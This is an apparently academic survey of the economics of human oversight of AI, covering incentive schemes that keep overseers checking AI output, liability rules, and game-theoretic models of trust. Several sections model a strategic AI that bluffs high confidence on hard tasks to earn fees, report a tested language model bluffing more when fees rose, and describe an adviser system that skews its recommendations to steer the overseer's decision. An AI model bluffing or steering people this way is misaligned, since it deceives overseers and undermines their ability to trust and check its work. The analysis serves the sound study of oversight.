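Yin and colleagues propose a scheme that rewards workers for catching errors and gives them more errors to catch. On a random share of tasks, the employer shows the worker a wrong AI output and pays her a bonus if she corrects it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 20 justifies a check that costs 1, however rare the AI's own errors are. The employer again pays about 1 per task. The worker knows how common planted errors are, but she must not be able to recognise them without checking. The employer can plant errors by altering the AI's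 outputs, which is easy to do on a large scale, but the errors may look artificial. It can also reuse real past mistakes if it has enough of them.

In simulations of data labelling, the scheme was used together with a matching rule for choosing which items to label. This cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on a political survey and 70% on protein data. The simulated workers followed the model's assumptions about effort, so these savings are not evidence that real people would stay alert.

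If keeping people vigilant is too expensive, a firm may rationally delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, Bastani and Cachon conclude, according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. They also recommend AI whose failures are predictable. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong and each check costs $1. If the overseer cannot tell which tasks are likely to be wrong, catching an error must be worth at least $10 to justify checking. If all ten errors fall among 20 tasks that she can recognise, she can skip the other 80, and catching an error need only be worth $2. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work. People do seem to adjust their effort to how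 likely the AI is to be wrong, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that they put in less when its predictions are confident.

### Bonuses for independent decisions

An employer can also reward the overseer for working without the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) start from Bansal and colleagues' rule that the effort of solving a task herself lowers the accuracy she requires of the AI. They add a bonus for each task she solves correctly on her own. If the bonus equals the extra effort divided by her own success rate, it exactly cancels the effect of effort on her choice.

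In the running example without checks, the overseer always succeeds when she does the task herself, but this takes 3 points more effort than accepting the AI's recommendation. A bonus of 3 for doing the task herself raises her threshold belief from 0.7 to 1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she does every task herself and gets them all right. But the value of the work minus her effort falls from 7 to 6 per task, because the bonus compensates her for the extra effort without reducing it. Holstein and colleagues describe her original behaviour as over-reliance because their benchmark counts only accuracy, not effort.

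They tested the idea on 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. One group earned £0.06 per correct answer. The second earned £0.03, plus a fixed bonus of £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the task themselves. The third also earned £0.03, but their bonus for solving it themselves was £0.06 and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for all three groups.

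| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI answers accepted where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Rate of choosing to solve, then giving the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed people's choices substantially but had little effect on how well they did. Overall accuracy differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant using weighted tests, but groups of 60 people are too small to distinguish them reliably from chance. The targeted bonus produced a larger gain, about a quarter of a standard deviation, on images where people outperform the AI, which is where the theory predicts a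 gain.

The fall in acceptance also overstates the fall in reliance. Participants saw the AI's answer before they chose to solve the problem themselves, so they could collect the bonus by entering the same answer. Some of the matching answers must reflect honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they chose to solve for the money even when they agreed with the AI. A bonus for independence is hard to enforce if the employer sees only which button a person pressed.

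### Can a less accurate AI lead to better decisions?

In the first table above, final accuracy fell when the AI improved. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this effect. A recruiter can either make an effort that guarantees she judges a candidate correctly or rely on the AI's signal. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2, she makes the effort only when the signal leaves her less than 80% sure. She is always right with a useless AI, because she always makes the effort, and with a perfect AI, because its signal is always right. With an AI between these extremes, she sometimes accepts a fairly convincing signal that is wrong.

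This result holds only if human effort produces better answers than the AI does and the measure of success leaves out that effort. The recruiter herself gains from a better signal. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans had already reached a related conclusion about firms in 2020. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises it, an organisation may invest less in AI reliability if doing so keeps people gathering information the organisation values.

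Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured this ability, so he could score every decision. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. The figures below cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

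| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they were also more accurate is much weaker. Their one-point advantage in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, their advantage was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

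Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters added little to either system. With the 75% accurate AI, they did about as well as the AI alone, and with the 85% accurate AI, they were only about 74% accurate. He argues that, on this task, removing the recruiters would be better than making them more attentive. He also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the percentage. For instance, one was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

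The recruiters' override rates support his objection. With the AI that was right 85% of the time, they overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations. To end up with 74% accuracy, they must have corrected roughly 8 errors and replaced about 18 right recommendations with wrong decisions. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode 15% of its recommendations. A wish to save effort cannot explain these overrides, because following the AI was both easier and more accurate. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people spend less time when the AI is better, but poor evidence that a firm should choose a worse AI.

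### The price of disagreeing

Overriding a recommendation can expose the overseer to a loss even when it takes no effort. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) treat the recommendation as a default. An overseer who departs from it and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra loss, such as an audit, public blame or regret.

Suppose that detaining a defendant who would have behaved well causes society a loss of 1, and releasing one who reoffends causes a loss of 3. A judge who weighs only these losses releases a defendant if the risk of reoffending is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose she also expects a personal loss of 4 if she releases someone against the AI's recommendation and that person reoffends. When the AI recommends detention, her limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. She then detains a defendant whose risk she correctly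 puts at 20%, although the average loss to society is 0.8 from detention and would be 0.6 from release.

Defying a recommendation can bring the judge an extra loss, so she would lean towards following it even if it gave her no new information. Giving her a recommendation can therefore be worse than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often issue the recommendation that brings this loss when defied, or should issue none when it is least certain. The judge then has less information, but she can act on her own without the extra loss.

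In *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024), the overseer wants to be right but prefers the AI to be wrong, whatever she decides. An AI error lets her share the blame when she is also wrong and makes her look better by comparison when she is right. Either motive alone is enough to produce the paper's results.

For example, an overseer must say whether a scan is clear or abnormal, and 60% of scans are clear. Her own reading is right 80% of the time, and the AI's is right 75% of the time, independently of hers. She earns 1 if her final answer is right, loses 1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and loses 3 if she is wrong and the AI is right. When she reads a scan as clear and the AI calls it abnormal, her reading is right two times in three. Overriding the AI earns her 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3 on average, and following it earns her 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. She is therefore indifferent between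 the two, even though she correctly believes that the AI is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

If the AI's accuracy rises slightly above 75%, she follows it in all such cases, which make up 18 of every 100 scans. She would have been right on 12 of them, but by following the AI she is right on only 6. The AI's improvement therefore lowers her overall accuracy from 81% to 75%.

The drop occurs because her penalty for being wrong alone exceeds her reward for being right alone, and checking costs play no part in it. If the two are equal, the drop disappears. If the reward is larger, she overrides too readily, and an improvement in her own skill can cause a similar drop. Lagziel and Tsodikovich conclude that an organisation could correct either tendency by adjusting rewards and liability.

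### Liability, and what acceptance reveals

Liability law determines how much of the damage from a wrong decision the overseer bears. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who receives a prediction, such as whether a patient has cancer, and can then make an effort to learn whether treatment would help. The benefit of this effort to her is the product of her share of the liability, the error rate she believes the AI has, the damage, and the chance that what she learns would change the decision.

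Suppose an AI error would cause damage of 100, and the overseer believes that the AI errs 10% of the time and that checking has a 50% chance of preventing the damage when it does. Checking is then worth 5 to her if she is liable for all of the damage and 2.5 if she is liable for half. It is also worth 2.5 if she is liable for all of it but believes that the error rate is only 5%. Someone who sees only her effort, or how often she accepts the AI's recommendations, cannot tell the last two cases apart. But telling her the true error rate would help only if her belief was wrong.

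Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability is best when users judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Users then take the whole damage into account, and so does the manufacturer, because users will pay more for a more accurate system. If users overestimate the AI's accuracy, they make too little effort even when fully liable, and the manufacturer may choose the wrong level of accuracy because the price depends on users' beliefs. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but only under certain conditions, because it also weakens users' reason to make an effort. European law on this is still changing. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024 but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

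An experimenter can separate the effects of costs and beliefs by changing the payoffs while keeping the information the same. Holstein and colleagues did this in effect, since all three of their groups classified images from the same set and saw the same AI's answers and confidence levels. The fixed-bonus group accepted 13% of the AI's answers and the group without a bonus accepted 50.5%, although nothing about the AI gave the fixed-bonus group a reason to think it less accurate. A high acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that people overestimate an AI. To predict what an overseer will do, we need to know her costs as well as her beliefs.

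## How do predictions change when each side acts on its own beliefs?

Costs and penalties set the overseer's threshold belief. Her estimate of how likely the AI is to be right determines whether she is above or below that threshold, and two overseers with the same payoffs can form different estimates from the same report.

Suppose two overseers each face the last task of the Confidence Game, with the AI's expected ability still at 0.6. The trusting overseer gives the AI a 0.4 probability of being honest, and the wary one gives it 0.1. Both expect a strategic AI to report high confidence on every task. By the same calculation as before, the trusting overseer estimates the chance of success after a high report at about 0.73, and the wary one estimates it at 0.675. The threshold is 0.7, so the trusting overseer accepts and the wary one refuses.

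A model that gives both of them the same prior must predict one of their choices incorrectly. If the shared probability of honesty is above 0.25, the model predicts that both accept, and if it is below 0.25, that both refuse. At exactly 0.25 both are indifferent, so the model could allow for a mixture of choices, but it could not predict who would accept and who would refuse.

### The two predictions side by side

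Let B(q, s | m) be the probability that the overseer gives, after message m, to the AI being of type q and following reporting strategy s. Let u(a | q, s, m) be her expected payoff from action a in that case. The subjective-belief prediction is the action a that maximises

Σ B(q, s | m) · u(a | q, s, m),

where the sum runs over every type and strategy she considers possible. In the running example, this amounts to comparing one number, her probability of success after the report, with 0.7.

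The wary overseer's decision depends as much on how she expects the AI to behave as on which type she believes it is. If she expected a strategic AI to bluff on only half of its hard tasks, she would expect 78 high reports in 100 tasks instead of 96. She would then put the chance of success after a high report at 0.76 and accept, although she trusts the AI no more than before.

Under the common-prior prediction, the probabilities of the types come from the shared prior, and the AI's strategy must be a best response to what the overseer actually does.

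| | Common-prior prediction | Subjective-belief prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Payoffs, one prior, each player's private information, and a rule for choosing among equilibria | Payoffs, and each person's own beliefs about the AI's type and behaviour |
| What it rules out | Wrong expectations about the AI's strategy, and different beliefs among people with the same information | Choices that are not best given the person's own beliefs |
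| What would refute it | People with the same information and payoffs who hold different beliefs and choose accordingly | A person who acts against her own measured belief when her payoffs are known |

The rule for choosing among equilibria matters even for the trusting overseer, because with honesty at 0.4 there is also an equilibrium in which reports carry no information and she refuses everything.

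A common prior can still explain the two overseers' choices if they have different information. Suppose both start with a 0.25 probability that the AI is honest, and each then reads one review of it. Honest AIs get a favourable review 80% of the time and strategic ones 40% of the time. A favourable review raises the probability of honesty to 0.4, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.1. The overseers make the same choices as before, but the two explanations differ in what happens if they share their information. If they read different, independent reviews, both should revise the probability to about 0.18 and refuse. If they instead started from different priors, they have no evidence to exchange and can keep their original beliefs.

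The common prior was disputed from the start. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, draw on a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who recalled that the controversy centred on the assumption that players know the true distribution of types. Their method for programming an agent to interact with unfamiliar players does not make this assumption. The agent lists some types, each a complete description of how another player might behave. It updates the probability of each type as it watches the other players, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It need not assume that the others reason in the same way.

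### When the AI misjudges the overseer

An AI can also be wrong about the overseer. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) models such cases by giving each player its own version of the game and beliefs about the other's version. Suppose a strategic AI thinks it faces the trusting overseer but actually faces the wary one. It reports high on a hard task, expecting a fee, but she refuses. Both chose well in their own versions of the game, but the AI predicted her response incorrectly.

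The opposite mistake, where the AI faces the trusting overseer but thinks it faces the wary one, can help the overseer. The AI expects refusal whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by bluffing and may tell the truth. If it does, 90% of the high reports that the trusting overseer accepts lead to success, compared with the 73% the overseer expected.

When another task will follow, the AI also has to judge how much trust it would lose by failing. In the earlier two-round example, an AI that cares enough about the next fee bluffs on about 29% of its hard tasks if the overseer starts out 50% sure of its honesty, and on all of them if she starts out 80% sure. If the AI thinks she is 50% sure when she is actually 80% sure, it misses fees it could have collected safely. If it thinks she is 80% sure when she is actually 50% sure, and she expects it to bluff on every hard task, it loses the next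 fee after seven in ten of its bluffs.

The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested erred on the side of caution. It bluffed more when the overseer had a higher opinion of its honesty and ability, but almost all of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the model's own estimate of how likely the overseer was to accept. In equilibrium, an AI whose reputation could survive a failure always bluffs, however much it values the current fee. In that setting, the model's bluffing rate instead rose by 16 percentage points when the fee became valuable enough to make bluffing worthwhile for an AI with a fragile reputation. The theory's decision rule closely matched this change, giving a rise of 17 points, when the researchers replaced the correct beliefs about the next fee with the model's stated expectations.

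### What rationality alone implies

Each side can hold beliefs about the other side's beliefs, including the other side's beliefs about its own, and so on without end. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) credits Harsanyi's common prior with solving this regress. A modeller can also avoid it by taking the overseer's belief about the AI's behaviour as given, which is enough to predict a single choice but not to work out which beliefs the overseer could reasonably hold.

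Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently proposed the concept of rationalizability. A player's strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief includes only strategies that are themselves best responses to some belief the others could hold, and so on. The concept still assumes common knowledge that everyone is rational, but no longer requires the players' expectations to be correct.

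If the wary overseer's prior of 0.1 is common knowledge, she refuses in every equilibrium. But she could rationally accept a high report if she expected even a strategic AI to report truthfully. The AI could rationally report truthfully if it expected her to refuse everything, since no report would then earn a fee. It could expect her to refuse everything if it thought she expected constant bluffing. She could expect constant bluffing if she thought the AI expected her to accept high reports, and accepting them is where the chain began. Both accepting and refusing are therefore rationalizable, and the equilibrium prediction depends on her forecasting the AI's strategy correctly.

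Rationality alone determines more of the overseer's choices when she thinks the AI is more likely to be honest. In the worst case for her, strategic AIs would report low on every easy task and high on every hard one. Even then, at least two thirds of high reports come from easy tasks if she gives honesty a probability above 4/7 (about 57%). She should then accept high reports and refuse low ones, whatever she expects strategic AIs to do. An overseer who thinks honesty is 60% likely would make the same choices as one who thinks it is 90% likely, so a modeller can predict those choices without knowing which probability she holds.

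Halpern and Moses (2016) explain how rationalizability differs from equilibrium in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*. Rationalizable strategies are those that players could choose when their rationality is common knowledge. Adding a common prior over everyone's strategies gives correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on related private signals, such as separate advice from a mediator. Nash equilibrium also requires each player's choice to be statistically independent of the others' choices.

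Bernheim argued that players need some special reason to expect an equilibrium, such as an agreement or a shared habit. In an example he borrowed from Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals would go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a local and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious meeting place. Bernheim also conceded that his own concept, rationalizability, often permits too many strategies. His main example has a single equilibrium, but three of each player's four strategies are rationalizable.

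### Beliefs that are wrong in a particular way

Other concepts allow mistaken beliefs but limit the kind of mistake. Level-k models assume that each player thinks the others reason one step less than she does. Suppose that a level-0 AI reports truthfully and a level-0 overseer believes every report. A level-1 overseer thinks the AI is truthful, so she expects a 90% success rate after a high report and accepts it. A level-1 AI thinks the overseer believes every report, so it bluffs on every hard task. A level-2 overseer expects this bluffing. The wary overseer therefore accepts a high report at level 1 but refuses it at level 2, while the trusting one accepts at both levels.

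These models still assume that each player chooses the best response to their beliefs about the others, but they don't assume those beliefs are correct. The modeller therefore has to specify what level-0 players do and how common each level is. In their survey of the evidence, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) conclude that people's first responses to a game often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k and similar models often predict those responses better than equilibrium does. This makes the models most relevant to overseers who are new to an AI.

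People may also know how often others take an action without seeing how that action depends on what the others know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) builds this mistake into equilibrium. Players still respond optimally and correctly predict how often others take each action, but they underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays because she ignores what the lower bids implied about the item's value.

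Suppose an overseer thinks the AI is honest with probability 0.5 and correctly expects 80 high reports in 100 tasks. If she is fully cursed, she thinks high reports are equally common on easy and hard tasks, so she learns nothing from a report. Her estimate stays at the AI's average success rate, 0.66, and she refuses the AI's help after high reports, even though it succeeds on 75% of those tasks. In the one-parameter version, a number x between 0 and 1 measures how much she neglects the link between reports and difficulty, and x = 0 gives Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Her estimate after a high report is 0.75 − 0.09x, so she refuses once x exceeds about 0.56.

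The same neglect can cause over-reliance. If the AI's expected ability is 0.75, its average success rate is 0.75, and a fully cursed overseer accepts everything, including work the AI warns her about. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) changes the prediction for overseers who have already seen the report. Its players learn from actions they observe and neglect the link only when they reason about actions they have not yet seen. An overseer might then heed a warning she has seen but fail to allow for such warnings when setting a rule in advance.

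In a subjective equilibrium, each player responds optimally to her own beliefs, and what then happens matches what those beliefs predict (Kalai and Lehrer 1991, *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*). Players need not share a prior or be right about situations that never arise. The earlier overseer who thought that an 80% accurate AI was right only 60% of the time meets both conditions. She does every task herself and earns exactly the 6 points she expects, so more experience of the same kind gives her no reason to change her mind.

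Kalai and Lehrer showed that such behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium when the players can observe everything the others do. An overseer who learns how the AI performs only by accepting its work does not meet that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Kalai and Lehrer later found that the result does not extend to more general settings. Albrecht and colleagues also describe work in which players with different priors learn to play a stable outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. One such outcome is self-confirming equilibrium, which is closely related to Kalai and Lehrer's concept.

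### An adviser who plays on the overseer's weights

One side can exploit the other when it understands the other's beliefs but the other does not understand its strategy. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an overseer who must estimate a number. She receives a recommendation from an adviser, such as her company's decision-support system, and with probability p also asks a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer but does not know whether she will ask for it.

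The overseer weights each source by its perceived precision, meaning the variance of her prior divided by the variance she expects in that source's errors. If her prior estimate is μ, the adviser recommends A with weight a, and the personal AI recommends P with weight b, she decides on

(μ + aA + bP) / (1 + a + b).

If she doesn't consult the personal AI, the terms with b drop out. The adviser wants her decision to land on a target T and minimises the average squared miss. Its best recommendation is

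A = T + (T − μ)/a + Δ(T − P), where Δ = (1 + 1/a) · pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

Here t is b/(1 + a), the weight on the personal AI relative to everything else. The middle term cancels the pull of her prior. The last term, the counteraction, moves the recommendation away from the target in the direction opposite the personal AI's answer.

Suppose the target and her prior estimate are both 100, the personal AI gives 140, a = 1, and b = 2. Then t = 1.

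| Chance that she consults the personal AI | Adviser's recommendation | Her decision if she does not consult it | Her decision if she does | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 84 | 92 | 116 | 160 |
| 67% | 73 | 87 | 113 | 178 |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

If she always or never consults the personal AI, the adviser knows how she will decide and can hit the target exactly. Otherwise, the adviser has to make one recommendation for two cases that call for 100 and 20. If she consults the personal AI 50% of the time, the larger miss occurs when she consults it, so consulting it more often raises the average loss. At 80%, the larger miss occurs when she doesn't, so consulting it more often lowers the average loss. The loss peaks where the two misses are equal, at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is two thirds here. If the adviser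 can only partly predict the personal AI's answer, the unpredictable part adds a loss that remains even when she always consults it.

Counteraction grows with her trust in the personal AI only up to a point. At a 50% chance of consultation, it is strongest when t is about 1.4. Beyond that, the adviser can do so little about the cases in which she consults the personal AI that it concentrates on those in which she doesn't, and its loss keeps rising.

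The adviser can steer the overseer only because she takes its number for an honest estimate. In the last row of the table, the adviser recommends 20 so that she will choose 100. An overseer who understood this would stop treating the number as an honest estimate. The model thus predicts her choice from her subjective beliefs and assumes that the adviser knows those beliefs exactly. Whether she benefits depends on the adviser's target, which may be the truth or whatever suits its employer.

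Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When people saw advice labelled as coming from a company AI and a personal AI, their final forecasts put an average weight of 0.35 on their own first estimate, 0.37 on the company AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. The researchers then tried a simple form of counteraction by setting the company AI's advice as far from the correct answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so that averaging the two would have given the exact answer.

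Participants' average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher). The weights may explain why so much error remained. If a participant's first estimate is 60 too high and the personal AI is 40 too high, these weights leave a final error of about 17, because the first estimate adds 21 and the two pieces of advice together remove only about 4. The researchers also used the correct answer to construct the advice, and a real adviser wouldn't have that answer.

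The experiment also suggests that a single p does not fit everyone. In some rounds, participants had to type a short code in time to see the personal AI's advice. In the two rounds with the shortest code, they succeeded about half the time. If everyone had had the same independent chance in each of these rounds, about 34 of the 69 participants would have seen the advice exactly once. Only 12 did, while 28 never saw it and 29 saw it both times. An adviser that knew which kind of person it faced could avoid much of the loss that the model attributes to uncertainty.

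### Can free beliefs explain anything?

Critics of the subjective approach object that it can fit any behaviour and therefore can't predict what an overseer will do. If she accepts the AI's recommendation, the modeller says she thought success was more than 70% likely, and if she refuses, that she thought it was less likely. The objection is correct when the modeller infers her beliefs from the same choices they are meant to explain.

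Researchers can test belief-based predictions by measuring the beliefs first. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants state on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the AI's next answer is to be correct, and choose whether to let it answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) measures beliefs before and after an AI recommendation. Suppose the payoffs are known and justify accepting a recommendation only when its chance of success is above 60%. An overseer who puts the chance at 60% and still accepts is then evidence against the prediction.

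An overseer's belief after the report, stated as a single number, is enough to predict her current choice, but not always her next one. She may hold a belief of 73% because she doubts the AI's honesty or because she doubts its ability, and the same failure could change that belief by a different amount in each case. *Belief Updating and Delegation* therefore also asks people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, or incorrect.

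The other reply is to restrict the beliefs. Cursed equilibrium adds only one number to the standard model, and Eyster and Rabin found that values above zero fit a broad range of experimental data better than zero does. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) instead limits players to beliefs that they could have learned from data. It points out that a common prior determines both which data people are likely to see and how they interpret them. Separating these two roles lets people interpret the same data differently, within limits. The prediction is then a range of probabilities for each action, which narrows to a single value if the players share a prior.

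Assuming a common prior does not fully prevent modellers from choosing assumptions to fit the decisions they observe, either. In the example of the two reviews, a modeller who never saw the reviews could choose their contents to fit each overseer's decision, just as another modeller could choose the overseer's prior.

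## When does the assumption of a shared prior fail?

The two overseers who had read different reviews would agree once they exchanged them. If they had started from different priors, they could still disagree after the exchange. Game theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether rational people can hold different priors. The answer determines what a model may assume about an overseer, her AI and the people who built it.

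### The case for a shared prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the common prior assumption, also called the Harsanyi doctrine. On this view, differences in belief must come from differences in information, so two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

Economists let tastes differ from person to person without explanation, but Aumann argues that probabilities should not be treated the same way. He points out that nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be, whereas people do ask experts for probabilities and criticise those who let wishes influence their estimates. Under the shared-prior assumption, a model can use payoffs to represent an overseer who minds errors more than the developer does, but it cannot make her more optimistic than the developer without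 explaining why.

His other reason is practical, since the theory predicts much less without the assumption. In his example, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has one safe option and two risky ones. If both play safe, the first player wins 1 from the second. If only one plays safe, that player wins 2. If both take risks, the first player wins 9 when their choices match and loses 9 when they differ. Under a common prior, rational players both play safe. But if the first player expects the choices to match two times in three, and the second expects them to differ two times in three, both take risks and each expects to win 3 from the other.

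Harsanyi had allowed for different priors, calling this the "inconsistent case", but Aumann reports that few economists took it up.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people have very different information and don't tell each other what it is.

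Suppose an AI handles four equally common kinds of task, A, B, C and D, and everyone knows that it gets A and D right and B and C wrong. The overseer can tell from the client's name whether a task belongs to the first two kinds (A or B) or the last two (C or D). The developer can tell from the system log only whether the task is a D.

| Kind of task | AI's answer | Overseer's probability that it is right | Developer's probability that it is right |
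|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | Wrong | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | Wrong | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| D | Right | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the task is an A. The overseer's probability is 1/2 and the developer's is 1/3. The overseer knows that the task is an A or a B, and the developer would say 1/3 for either, so she knows his probability. He knows hers because she says 1/2 for every task. Both therefore know that they disagree, even though they share a prior.

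However, their numbers are not yet common knowledge. The developer cannot rule out that the task is a C. If it were, the overseer could not tell it from a D, for which he would say 1. So he doesn't know that she knows his number.

He then announces 1/3, which rules out D for both of them. She replies with 1/2 again. He learned nothing from her first 1/2, but with D excluded, if the task were a C, she would now know it and say 0. Her second 1/2 therefore rules out C. He knows that the task is an A or a B, and he moves to 1/2.

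The proof uses the smallest set of kinds that both people commonly know to contain the true one. Each person's information sorts the kinds into groups, and every group lies entirely inside or outside this set. If it is common knowledge that the overseer's probability that the AI is right is q, then it must be q in each of her groups inside the set. The average over those groups is also q, so the AI is right on a share q of the whole set. If the developer's probability is commonly known to be r, the same reasoning gives a share r. Both shares describe the same set under the same prior, so q = r.

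At the start of the example, the set contains all four kinds. The overseer's 1/2 matches the overall share, two in four. The developer's probability is 1/3 in one group and 1 in the other, so it isn't common knowledge and the theorem does not yet apply. After the announcements, the set contains only A and B, and both people say 1/2. Agreement hasn't made them accurate, since the AI's answer is in fact right. (Formal protocols for reaching agreement build on exchanges like this one.)

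### The case against

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris uses the theorem to argue against the assumption. He argues that if people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree about anything. People who seem rational do so all the time, so an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world.

Bayesian rationality does not by itself require equal priors either. Leonard Savage's theory of choice derives utilities and probabilities separately for each person, from that person's own consistent choices. An overseer who assigns a probability of 0.8 and a developer who assigns 0.6 can both satisfy its axioms given the same evidence. Aumann concedes that the common prior is the one part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He suggests an extra axiom that would supply it, roughly that people with the same information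 who know each other to be rational never bet against each other.

Hanson (2001), however, in *Why Common Priors*, considers two Bayesians who think about where their priors came from. If both believe the process was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior, the two priors must be the same. The overseer can stay at 0.8 only if she and the developer disagree about those origins. For example, she may think her years in the clinic gave her a better starting point than his years in software.

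Open disagreement also does not prove that people lack a common prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior people share, that each person updates on it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that people update only on truths. Weakening any one of these assumptions can allow people with the same prior to disagree even when their probabilities are common knowledge.

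Suppose the overseer and the developer both started with a prior of 0.6, and she then saw a successful test that raised her estimate to 0.8. If he suspects that she has always been an optimist, he can infer little about the test from her estimate and may stay near 0.6. Morris's argument therefore doesn't show that their priors differ. It is still an objection to applied models, which usually assume both a common prior and common knowledge of it.

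#### A prior that nobody held

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raises a different objection, which is that the common prior may describe a stage that never existed. In the vendor example, the common prior gave a 60% chance that the AI was strong, before the vendor knew its own AI. But the vendor may have known all along, in which case it is unclear whose belief the 60% was.

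Gul considers two answers. The first is that the model only describes people's current beliefs, including the overseer's beliefs about the AI, the vendor's beliefs about hers, and so on. The earlier stage then has no meaning, so an assumption about what people believed in it has none either. The second is that the earlier stage is real. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and finds it problematic that players would then share a prior and hold beliefs about their own actions.

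Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica*, restating the doctrine as the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman). This version is a claim about how to explain present beliefs, and it could hold even if the earlier stage never took place. But applying it requires a way to tell from present beliefs alone whether such an explanation is possible. Morris (2020) recalls in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that Aumann's student Yossi Feinberg set out to find one.

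### A test using bets

Suppose it is common knowledge that the overseer puts the AI's accuracy at 0.8 and the developer puts it at 0.6. No common prior fits these beliefs. If the developer sold the overseer a ticket for 0.7 that pays 1 if the AI's next recommendation is right, each would expect to gain 0.1. The threshold belief in the running example is also 0.7, so the overseer accepts work from the AI that the developer, in her place, would do himself.

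The general result is that a common prior exists if and only if no bet is always commonly known to be attractive to everyone. A bet here is a set of payments that add up to zero and may depend on anything uncertain in the model, including what each person knows.

One half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a common prior exists and everyone expects to gain from a bet, whatever they learn. Then each person's expected gain, averaged over everything they might learn using the common prior as weights, is positive, so the total across people is positive too. But the payments add up to zero in every case, so the total must be zero.

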